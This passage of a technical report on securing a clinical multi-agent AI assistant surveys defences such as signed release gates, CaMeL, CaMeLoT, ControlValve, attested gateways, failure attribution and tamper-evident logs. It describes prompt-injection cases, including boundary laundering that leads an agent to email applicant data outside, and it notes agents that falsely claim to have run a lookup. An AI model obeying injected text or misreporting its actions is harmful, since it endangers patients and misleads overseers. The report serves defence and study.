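All the controls that use signatures fail if an attacker obtains the signing key, because the attacker can then sign false messages. The intruders on Langflow servers were already looking for passwords and keys. Keeping the signing key in separate hardware prevents an intruder from copying it, but an intruder who controls the server can still get the hardware to sign false messages.

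### Enforcing the allergy check

In the clinician's case, a hospital could require a fresh, signed allergy result for the same patient before any treatment answer reaches the screen. The check has to run outside the orchestrator, or an attacker who controls the orchestrator could skip it. It could run in a small separate program, the release gate, between the orchestrator and the screen.

1. The clinician opens a chart and asks about amoxicillin. The gate gets the patient number p directly from the healthcare platform and generates a random number n for this request.
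2. The orchestrator includes n when it looks up the allergies. The platform returns a result r, which contains the patient number, the allergy list and n, and signs the whole result.
3. The orchestrator completes its other steps and sends the gate the draft answer with r.
4. The gate releases the draft only if the platform's signature on r is valid, patient(r) = p and number(r) = n.

The gate accepts only a result that contains n, so the lookup must have run during this request. The orchestrator can still fetch the kidney function and the guideline in any order.

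The gate can also compare recommended drugs with the signed allergy list, a fixed check that the pipeline would otherwise run. The table shows how the order rule performs with and without the gate's check.

| Altered run | Order rule alone | With the drug comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The allergy lookup never runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| The lookup fails and the orchestrator fills in "no known allergies" | Blocked | Blocked |
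| The lookup uses another patient's number | Blocked | Blocked |
| The orchestrator reuses an allergy result from last year | Blocked | Blocked |
| The orchestrator fetches the allergy but leaves it out of the context, and the model recommends amoxicillin | Released | Blocked |
| A weaker model recommends amoxicillin | Released | Blocked |
| An old kidney result leads to the wrong dose | Released | Released |
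| An added task sends the record to an outside address | Released | Released |
| Someone has deleted the allergy from the hospital's own record | Released | Released |
| Other software changes the answer after the gate | Released | Released |

The order rule alone proves that an allergy result exists, but not that the model received it. The drug comparison covers this gap for allergies. The gate stops the patient mix-up only because it gets the patient number from the platform. If the orchestrator supplied the number, it could give the gate the same wrong number it used for the lookup.

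Signatures don't catch a deleted allergy because the platform signs whatever the record contains. To prevent changes after the gate, the gate could sign the text it releases and the display software could check that signature. Preventing the record leak requires a different control, such as a list of permitted tasks and destinations.

The hospital could add a similar rule for kidney function, but the gate would have to check the date of the test as well as the date of the signature, because the platform might sign a two-year-old result today. Someone has to write and maintain each rule, and an attacker can still use any fact that the rules don't cover.

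The gate must also reliably recognise treatment answers. If the orchestrator labels them, an attacker can label a recommendation as general information. Applying the rule to every answer shown inside a patient's chart avoids this problem but adds some unnecessary lookups.

A fixed order could delay treatment when an unconscious patient arrives without identification or the healthcare platform is down, because clinicians would have to wait for a signed allergy result. The hospital could let them override the gate, with an on-screen warning that the allergies remain unchecked. But an attacker who could make lookups fail might then push clinicians into using the override, so overrides should be rare and should prompt clinicians to ask about allergies another way.

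### How CaMeL keeps outside text from choosing the next action

The release gate checks one result at the end, whereas CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) prevents outside text from changing the plan. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For the clinician's question, the steps would be as follows.

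1. A privileged model receives the question and descriptions of the available tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables, and the privileged model never reads them.
3. When the program has to make sense of outside text, such as the guideline passage, it calls a quarantined model, which has no access to tools.
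4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. These labels are the capabilities in CaMeL's name.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the data and allows or denies the call.

An instruction in the guideline passage to skip further record checks would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot remove the allergy lookup from a program that already exists. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes such trust labels mathematically. If two runs differ only in data labelled untrusted, any value that tests as trusted must be the same in both.

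A fixed plan does not protect the content of the answer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes control flow integrity, which fixes the calls, their order and the conditions on them, from data flow security, which protects the values that pass through those calls. The clinician's assistant mainly produces advice, so data flow security matters at least as much as control flow integrity. A false guideline could lead the quarantined model to recommend the wrong drug even if every step ran as planned.

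Policies can prevent some of this, for example by requiring that the allergy list come from the healthcare platform. But a policy that rejected every answer influenced by outside text would also reject every answer based on a guideline. Policies are easier to write for a clinic, where an allergy lookup has a fixed meaning, than for an agent that operates a computer screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that a mouse click has no fixed meaning.

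CaMeL also trusts the user's first message and the interpreter. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that a user might paste text written by an attacker into that message. An intruder who can run code on the server, as on the vulnerable Langflow servers, could change the program or switch off the policies, so CaMeL defends against attackers who supply text but not against those who have taken over the orchestrator.

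### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan before it sees any results, which keeps malicious instructions in those results out of the plan. Unlike openCHA's planner, it cannot revise the plan along the way, so the plan also leaves out useful instructions that appear in the results. For example, if the guideline advises checking for pregnancy before prescribing doxycycline, the plan can include that check only if the model anticipated it.

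*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how CaMeL protection affects performance on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. The researchers used 112 tasks, after removing 29 that no system could complete as written. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. To get these results, the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

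Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed only 49, though no task contained an attack. In 22 cases, the plan did not do what the user had asked, and a stronger model might do better on these. In another 17, both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it blocked the plan. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, but the source they cite for it is an unrelated paper on poisoned training data.

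Running two models also adds delay and expense, particularly when the quarantined model reads many documents. Tallam and Miller expect policies to become a burden, since each tool needs its own and a large organisation may have hundreds of tools. They also note that data can leak through the number of calls. If a plan queried an outside database once for each of a patient's diagnoses, the database's operator could count the diagnoses without reading any protected data.

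### Checking the order before the plan runs

CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about the whole run. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to add them. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, which represents each point in the program and the steps that could follow. A program called a model checker then searches the possible paths for any that break the rules before any tool runs.

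CaMeLoT has a standard form for the rule that one step may happen only after another. With made-up names for the clinician's tools, it would be

AG(call_show_answer ⇒ fetch_allergies_called).

AG means "in every state on every path", so the formula requires that whenever the plan shows an answer, it has already called the allergy lookup. If one branch lacks the lookup, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the problem to the privileged model and asks for a corrected plan, up to a set number of attempts.

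The researchers tested seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. They wrote one unsafe plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The choice of rules largely determined this result, because the researchers chose ones that CaMeL cannot easily express.

CaMeLoT and the simplified CaMeL were also tested on four unsafe plans that a language model had written. CaMeLoT caught all four, and the simplified CaMeL caught none. In one case, the user had said that time was short and asked the agent to skip the approval. A rule outside the prompt about the order of steps can therefore hold even when a legitimate user asks the agent to break it, although four plans are a small sample.

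This check runs before the tools do, so it cannot examine their results. A plan that calls the allergy lookup passes even if the lookup later times out or returns another patient's record. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo, and most of the other six depended on facts that exist only during the run. A hospital would still need something like the release gate to check the actual allergy result.

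CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans because of paths that would never occur in practice. It can produce these paths because it represents a loop as if the program might repeat or leave it at any point.

### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by its own instance of CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details, but the database contained a malicious instruction to email the details to an outside address.

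The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated this malicious text as untrusted data. But the orchestrator then put the summary inside an English request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. That agent's privileged model read the malicious text and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

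They also prove that this weakness is general, under mild assumptions about what users can ask the agents to do. If one agent in a hierarchy reads untrusted data, some user request will cause that data to become part of an instruction to an agent. The system then lacks control flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

Multi-CaMeL divides each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so untrusted text must go in the variables. In the clinician's case, the message might be an instruction to draft advice from the supplied guideline and allergy list, with both documents in the variables.

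The researchers adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attacks on each combination of model and defense.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from giving each agent its own CaMeL. The rates in the third column correspond to about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all of them boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped these too, but on AssetOpsBench it lowered task success by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

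Despite the zeros, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the system, might still succeed. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. They also ran CaMeL and multi-CaMeL without any security policies, so the results measure how well the plan was protected and give little evidence about protection against false data. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an existing plan runs. If the plan said to recommend amoxicillin whenever the allergy list was empty, an attacker could trigger that recommendation by emptying the list.

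ControlValve applies a looser version of the same idea to multi-agent systems. Jha, Triedman and colleagues proposed it in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). They first showed that attackers could evade defenses in which a language model judges whether each action serves the user's original goal. The judge has difficulty detecting a harmful action that looks like a reasonable step towards the goal, such as running a file because an error message seems to require it.

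*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes ControlValve's two stages. Before the task begins, a language model creates a graph of permitted agent sequences, with written rules for each transition. During the run, ordinary code rejects any transition missing from the graph, and a language model judges whether each permitted transition follows its rules.

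A false error message could not send work from the file-reading agent to the agent that runs code unless the graph allowed that transition. If an ordinary task needs the transition, only the written rules and the model that judges them can block the attack. A language model also generates the graph, and if it allows unnecessary transitions, they stay open for the whole task, even though no attacker influenced the planning.

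### Sealed gateways and signed responses

None of these designs prevents a gateway from rewriting messages to or from the model. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed AEGIS, a gateway whose operator cannot read or change the messages. The part that handles plain text runs inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. The hospital's software would use it as follows.

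1. The operator publishes the relay's source code. The hospital reviews the code, builds the program and records its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact program.
2. At the start of each session, the hospital's software asks the enclave for a signed statement of the program it is running. This is called attestation.
3. The software sends the patient's data only if the measurement matches and the encrypted connection ends inside that enclave.
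4. The relay forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the reply unchanged.

AEGIS is designed so that the gateway changes neither the request (G₁(c) = c) nor the reply (G₂(y) = y).

When Xie and colleagues tried the four gateway attacks, from rewriting tool calls to copying secrets, all four succeeded on an ordinary gateway and AEGIS blocked them all. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a four-megabyte one. All 300 test requests to three real providers succeeded, so speed and compatibility seem unlikely to be major obstacles.

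The protection depends on the hardware and on the quality of the code review. Attestation proves which program is running, but that program could still contain a flaw. Reviewers need to check only 851 lines. When the researchers planted ten faults in a test version, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

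AEGIS protects only the connection between the hospital and the provider. If the orchestrator has already removed the allergy, the relay delivers the incomplete context unchanged.

Provider signatures would let a hospital detect changes to a reply without trusting any relay. The signature would also need to cover the request. Otherwise, a dishonest gateway could remove a patient's allergy from the question and return the model's signed answer to the altered question. *AEX* (2026) proposes an extension to existing interfaces that binds a particular request to a particular response. It also distinguishes proof that the text so far is the start of the real reply from proof that the reply is complete, which matters if a gateway cuts off an answer before an important warning.

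*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes placing one program in front of the model and another beside the agent, with the untrusted relay between them. The two programs sign requests and replies. They can also encrypt the content so that the relay cannot read it, and tie each message to its session and turn so that the relay cannot reuse an old reply.

These are proposals, and there is no sign that major providers have adopted response signatures. Earlier research on dishonest gateways found no provider that enforced such a check, and Xie and colleagues say providers would have to opt into signing responses. For now, a hospital can avoid dishonest gateways by connecting directly to the provider, or reduce the risk with an attested gateway. A signature would show only that the model wrote the reply, which could still recommend amoxicillin because of a false guideline.

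### When human approval helps

Human approval makes an attack depend on a person's cooperation, as in Nagaraja and Bahsi's model. It suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, but works less well for frequent warnings. Tallam and Miller describe prompt fatigue, in which users approve requests without reading them, and propose matching controls to risk. Reading low-risk data would need only a basic check. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted data. Irreversible or external actions would need full checks and stronger approval. Tallam and Miller did not test this scheme in a working pipeline.

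A hospital could adapt it by letting the assistant look up records within an open chart without asking, but requiring approval before it orders a scan, changes a prescription or sends a record outside the hospital. Having to approve every lookup would take clinicians' time and train them to approve important requests without reading them.

For a prescription, the approval screen could load the drug, dose, patient and allergies directly from the healthcare platform instead of from the orchestrator's summary. The clinician's approval should apply to the exact order shown. If the approval covered only "the prescription", a compromised orchestrator could get approval for doxycycline and then submit amoxicillin.

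This arrangement would not help when the hospital's record is wrong, and clinicians sometimes accept bad advice even with the evidence in front of them. For known conflicts, such as a penicillin allergy, an automatic rule is more dependable than another request for approval. A clinician's judgment is more useful where no rule exists, for example when the patient remembers a reaction missing from the record.

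## How can an attack be told from an ordinary malfunction?

If the allergy lookup never runs, its result is missing from the log. A programming bug, a planning mistake by the model or an intruder who edited the workflow can cause this, and in each case the clinician sees the same recommendation of amoxicillin. The cause matters because fixing a bug ends the problem, but an intruder may have changed other steps or kept stolen keys.

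The type of failure doesn't identify the cause either. In their paper on *LumiMAS*, a monitoring system for groups of agents, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) match attacks and model errors to an existing list of failure types. They link one type, task derailment (agents drifting from their goal), to prompt injection and memory poisoning, but also to hallucination, in which a model makes something up without any attacker.

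### How often pipelines fail without an attacker

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 380 runs of three agent systems doing web research and software repairs. No one attacked the systems, but 220 runs (58%) failed. The tasks were difficult, so a clinical assistant that mostly looks up records might fail less often.

Solomon and colleagues used a list called MAST, a classification of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives its breakdown, based on more than 200 runs in seven frameworks. Specification problems, such as ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles, account for 41.77% of failures, misalignment between agents for 36.94%, and inadequate verification for 21.30%.

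For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with debugging experience label the errors in 148 runs. They found 841 errors and only four runs without any. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total, while faults in the surrounding system, such as failed logins and timeouts, were rare. The researchers added restrictions to the prompt for the software tasks to provoke more errors, so normal use would probably produce fewer.

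Frequent failures make attacks harder to recognise. Let a be the share of runs that someone attacks and b the share of other runs in which the lookup is missing anyway. If an attack always removes the lookup, then

P(attack | lookup missing) = a / (a + b(1 − a)).

Suppose an attacker removes the lookup from one run in 1,000. Bappy and colleagues found plans cut short in 38% of TRAIL runs, all of which had perfect security scores. If ordinary malfunctions dropped the lookup that often, attacks would account for only 0.3% of missing lookups. If malfunctions dropped it in 1% of runs, the share would be 9%, and at 0.01% it would be 91%. A second benefit of writing the lookup into fixed program code is therefore that accidental omissions become rarer, so each omission is stronger evidence that someone interfered.

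Unusual behaviour can also be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that agents running on Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) = 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τᵢ be the run as it would have continued with step i corrected. The responsible step is

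i* = min{i : Z(τᵢ) = 0}.

Chen and colleagues instead hold a later agent responsible if it had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. Suppose the planner omits the allergy lookup, and a review agent that was supposed to confirm the lookup approves the draft. Liao and colleagues would blame the planner, and Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer. Under either rule, the result is the same whether the planner made a mistake or followed an attacker's text.

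The table shows how often each method found the right step in Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 2025. The short runs average nine steps, and the long ones can exceed 100.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Early method, in which a model reads the whole log | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Liao and colleagues' method, with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
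| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The early method was no better than guessing. Liao and colleagues improved on it by tracing information backwards from the visible failure. They select up to four suspect steps and ask the model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

The last three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The percentages imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the best result for finding the right step in long runs is 11 out of 28. The margin of error is about 18 percentage points, which is too wide to rank the models. Finding the right agent is easier, and Claude Opus 5 found it in 82% of long runs.

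Zheng and colleagues also argue that models can locate failures better than their answers suggest. The small open model Qwen 7B found the right step in 14% of short runs with the best of three prompting methods. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity found it in 48%. Part of the gap may be because the classifier, unlike the prompted model, had learned from labelled failures. A hospital could use this method only with a model whose internal activity it can read.

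TRAIL tests the broader task of finding every error in a run and naming its type. In 2025, the best model got both the location and type right for 18% of errors in research tasks and 5% in software tasks. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) improved on these results by having a newer model, GPT-5.4, judge each step separately. Of the errors GPT-5.4 reported, 62% in research tasks and 64% in software tasks had the right location and type, compared with 15% and 1% when it read the whole log at once. These percentages leave out errors the model missed, and the researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. They also found inconsistent labels in TRAIL. When an agent repeatedly called a tool with invalid input, the annotators blamed the tool for some calls and the model for others.

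Someone usually has to notice a failure before attribution begins. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) formally defines an attribution method that returns nothing for a run judged normal. A fluent recommendation of amoxicillin would probably be judged normal until a pharmacist objected or the patient reacted.

### What a useful record contains

Many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this by having an agent search the logs for the step that caused each failure. The agent found the right step in 30% of runs with complete records, but in only 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. They also judged that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

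For each answer, a hospital would need to keep:

- the exact context sent to the model and the exact response received;
- the plan, including any revisions;
- every step that ran, with its time, inputs and result;
- the identity of each model, tool, agent and gateway that responded;
- the version of every workflow file and chat template;
- the memory entries that the orchestrator retrieved;
- the text that the clinician saw.

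In the assistant that Nagaraja and Bahsi describe, this information is spread across the planner, the executor and the data pipeline, so recording only the model calls would miss much of it.

File versions are especially useful for telling attacks from malfunctions. The orchestrator can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. If the workflow's fingerprint changed but no developer released a new version, an intruder is a likely explanation. If the change matches an approved release, a bug is more likely. A dishonest developer could also have made that change, and the record would show who made it but not why.

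An intruder may try to alter the log too. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by linking its entries. If rᵢ is a new entry, H is the fingerprint function and ∥ means "followed by", the log stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ).

Editing an old entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. An intruder with full control could recalculate the whole chain or delete its latest entries, so the hospital should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate computer. That computer could also raise an alarm if the fingerprints stop arriving. Such an alarm might have exposed the Langflow intruder who switched off a server's audit log.

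The chain protects entries after the orchestrator writes them, but a compromised orchestrator can write false ones. The healthcare platform should therefore keep its own log of requests. If the orchestrator's log contains an allergy lookup and the platform's log doesn't, one of the logs is wrong. The code that makes the request should write the orchestrator's entry, because an agent may claim to have run a lookup that it didn't.

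### Comparing the plan with the steps that ran

An omitted step is easy to find if the record contains both the plan and the executed steps. Software can list every planned step that has no matching entry, and every entry that was not planned. Some planners revise their plans during a run, so the software has to compare the steps after each revision with the revised plan.

This comparison detects few other faults, as the clinician's case shows.

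| What went wrong | Does the plan match the steps? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The executor skipped the allergy lookup | No | The comparison itself |
| The planner never included the lookup | Yes | A fixed list of required steps |
| The lookup used another patient's number | Yes, unless the software also compares inputs | The number of the chart that the clinician had open |
| A false result replaced the real allergy entry | Yes | The platform's own copy of its response |
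| The orchestrator left the allergy out of the context | Yes | The stored context |
| A gateway changed the model's reply | Yes | The provider's copy of the reply, if it keeps one |
| Other software changed the answer before display | Yes | The text that the clinician saw |

A false allergy result is the hardest of these to detect from inside the pipeline, because the right step ran at the right time and returned a result in the expected format. Only an independent copy of the data can show that the value is wrong.

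### Test patients and replay

A hospital can also test the assistant regularly with invented patients for whom it knows the right answer. One might have a penicillin allergy and a chest infection, so any recommendation of amoxicillin would be a failure. If a fault affects a share q of such answers, the probability that n independent tests reveal it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Sixty tests would have about a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 5% of answers.

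The calculation assumes that the fault affects invented test patients and real patients equally. It would fail for a chat template or gateway that acts only on a trigger, unless the tests happened to include that trigger. An attacker who can recognise the test patients can also leave the answers about them unchanged. The hospital therefore needs varied test cases that look like ordinary ones, and it has to keep them out of real care.

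Staff can replay a stored case by sending the same context to the same model again. Suppose the stored context includes the penicillin allergy, but the clinician saw a recommendation of amoxicillin. If the model recommends amoxicillin in 20 of 100 replays, its own error is enough to explain the original answer. If it recommends amoxicillin in none of them, its true error rate for this context is probably below 3%, which makes an altered reply or a substituted model more likely.

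Even then, the wrong answer may have been a rare mistake. An assistant that answers thousands of questions will occasionally make unlikely mistakes, and the staff chose this case because its answer was wrong. If the model gives the wrong answer every time, the fault may lie in the context, but the staff cannot tell from replay whether a bug or an attacker put it there.

An exact replay may also be impossible, because the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model, and the patient's record or the shared memory may have changed. Chen and colleagues gave their agent a working copy of each system so that it could rerun a failed task from a suspect step with a correction. This raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 runs. The agent also had the correct answer to each task, which a hospital investigating a disputed recommendation may lack.

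### Anomaly detectors

LumiMAS, a system by Solomon and colleagues, looks for unusual runs while the pipeline is working. It logs each agent's start and finish, every model call and every tool call. Neural networks called autoencoders learn to compress and reconstruct logs of normal runs. Because they reconstruct unfamiliar logs less accurately, a large difference between a log and its reconstruction triggers an alert. One autoencoder examines measurements such as duration and token counts, another examines the meaning of the agents' text, and a third combines the two.

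An agent then sorts each alert into a type of attack, a model error such as bias, or a harmless event. Another agent traces the problem to the agent that introduced it. Solomon and colleagues report that the system worked well on seven applications built on two platforms.

This approach comes closest to separating attacks from malfunctions automatically, but it works only if the attack changes how a run looks. The false entry "no known allergies" takes about as long to fetch as a true one and uses about as many tokens. If an intruder altered the workflow before the training logs were collected, the detector would learn the altered version as normal. The agent that sorts the alerts also reads the log, so text an attacker put there might influence its verdict.

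False alarms could overwhelm the staff who investigate alerts. If an assistant answers 2,000 questions a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal runs produces about 20 false alerts a day. If an attacker alters one answer a day and the detector always catches it, only about one alert in 21 is genuine.

Madvil and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often a detector raises false alarms about ordinary errors. Their system flagged some steps that had no labelled error. These made up 18% of flagged steps in research tasks and 14% in software tasks, although TRAIL's labels may have missed some errors. By default, one failed step marks the whole run as failed, so even a perfect detector would flag 144 of TRAIL's 148 runs. Madvil and colleagues suggest weighting errors by severity and by their effect on the outcome. A hospital might then receive an immediate alert for a missing allergy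 lookup and a weekly summary of formatting errors.

### Finding the affected patients

When a hospital discovers a fault, such as a workflow that has been skipping the allergy lookup, it has to find out whose answers were affected. It should not wait until it knows whether someone caused the fault deliberately.

1. Staff search the records for the first and last runs that used the faulty version, identified by its fingerprint. If the log has gaps, they go back to the last version they know was sound.
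2. They list every answer from that period that depended on the missing lookup.
3. They check what the pipeline saved from those runs. If a later answer used a wrong summary or memory entry, they add that answer to the list and check what the pipeline saved from it in turn.
4. They compare each answer with the patient's record and with what the clinician did, starting with the patients in most danger.

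The third step reverses Liao and colleagues' method, which traces a failure back to its source. The hospital starts with the source and traces its effects, which it can do only if the record identifies the memory entries behind each answer. Deleting the original false entry is not enough if agents have saved copies of it.

The hospital can find some affected patients without the orchestrator's log by searching its prescribing records for everyone with a recorded penicillin allergy who received a penicillin during the period. This is quick and doesn't rely on software that an intruder may have controlled. But it misses patients who received no treatment because the assistant wrongly advised reassurance, so staff still have to review the assistant's answers. After a patient mix-up, they have to check both the patient who received the wrong advice and the patient whose record the assistant used,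 since the second patient's private details may have appeared in someone else's chart.

Replay can help staff set priorities. They can rebuild the context with the correct allergy entry and see whether the model's advice changes. One unchanged reply is not enough to clear a patient, because the model might answer differently the next time.

Tracing also depends on how long the hospital keeps its logs. A false memory entry can influence answers for months, so deleting logs after 30 days could leave many affected patients unidentified. Keeping them longer has its own risk, because a log of every context contains large parts of the patients' records and would be valuable to a thief. The hospital could encrypt the full text, restrict access to it, and delete it sooner than the fingerprints and entry numbers, which it could still use to identify the answers that used a faulty component.

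## How serious is the risk, and which controls should come first?

Logs, signatures and approval screens require money and staff time, so a hospital has to decide which attacks to guard against first. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat orchestration errors as less likely than prompt injection in their goal-driven assessment. But in another assessment, they give both attacks 7.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software vulnerabilities.

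### Why the two assessments disagree

The goal-driven assessment rates likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), based on how much an attacker must know about clinical procedures and how technically difficult the attack is. Prompt injection gets a 4 because an ordinary user can attempt it without medical knowledge. Orchestration errors get a 2 if the attacker doesn't know how the hospital organises care, and a 3 if an insider or developer can edit the orchestrator's configuration. Nagaraja and Bahsi expect the attacker to need internal access, for example through a compromised plugin interface, or a foothold in the hospital's network.

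They then multiply likelihood by impact, also on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Impact | Risk score | Role of orchestration errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 | Indirect |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 | Indirect |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 | Direct |
| Mixed-up patients | 3 | 3 | 9 | Indirect |

Each likelihood is based on the most feasible route to the outcome, which for misdiagnosis and medication advice is prompt injection. The score of 20 therefore does not measure the danger from orchestration errors. If orchestration errors were the only route, the likelihood would be 2 or 3 and misdiagnosis would score 10 to 15.

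CVSS rates how easy a weakness is to exploit by where the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a legitimate user has to do something. It does not measure clinical knowledge. In their CVSS assessment, Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that the assistant has no defenses yet and that an attacker can reach the orchestrator over the network without an account. The table shows how the score changes under other assumptions about privileges, assuming the attack is otherwise simple and needs no help from a user.

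| What the attacker needs | Exploitability | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| No account | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| An ordinary account | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| An administrator's account | 1.23 | 4.9 |

If prompt injection required an ordinary account and orchestration errors required an administrator's, their CVSS scores would put them in the same order as the likelihood ratings. Most of the disagreement between the two rankings therefore comes from the assumption about what access each requires. The rest comes from clinical knowledge, which is a factor only in the goal-driven assessment.

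The attacks on Langflow support the CVSS assumption for servers exposed to the internet. But none of those intruders is known to have changed a clinical answer, which would also require the knowledge factored into the likelihood ratings. The goal-driven assessment better fits an orchestrator inside a well-protected hospital network.

### How an attack-defense tree produces a score

An attack-defense tree shows the attacker's goal at the top, the steps that lead to it below, and the defenses against each step. Nagaraja and Bahsi built three trees, one each for intervening in medical procedures, leaking patient records and blocking access to those records. The orchestrator also appears in the third tree, where an attacker traps it in endless loops between tools and agents. That attack scores 7.5 as well.

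Each attack has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which uses it. The exploitability of a single step is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

CVSS fixes the possible values of the four factors.

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Anywhere on the network 0.85; a neighbouring network 0.62; on the machine 0.55; physical contact 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
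| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85; an ordinary account 0.62; an administrator's account 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

Three rules combine the steps:

- If any one of several steps is enough, the attacker chooses the easiest, so E is the maximum.
- If the attacker needs all of them, the hardest one sets the limit, so E is the minimum.
- If one step must follow another, E is again the minimum.

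The execution step gets low complexity if most of the preconditions have low complexity. Otherwise, including in a tie, it gets high complexity.

Impact enters the calculation only at the top of the tree, so that a step shared by several attacks isn't counted more than once. For medical procedures, Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the damage to integrity (whether information is correct) as high, which is 0.56 in CVSS, and the damage to confidentiality and availability as zero.

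### The orchestration branch, step by step

The assistant is still a design and has no known vulnerabilities of its own, so Nagaraja and Bahsi use the CVSS ratings of published vulnerabilities that they consider similar to the weaknesses in its workflow.

1. The stand-in for missing integrity checks requires a user to do something, so E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84.
2. The stand-ins for weak authentication and shared memory require no privileges or user interaction, so for each, E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.
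3. The attacker needs only one of these three weaknesses, so the preconditions have E(P) = max(2.84, 3.89, 3.89) = 3.89.
4. All three have low complexity, so the execution step does too. It also needs no privileges or user interaction, which gives E(V) = 3.89.
5. Execution must follow a precondition, so the whole path has E = min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89.
6. The impact is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)] = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60.
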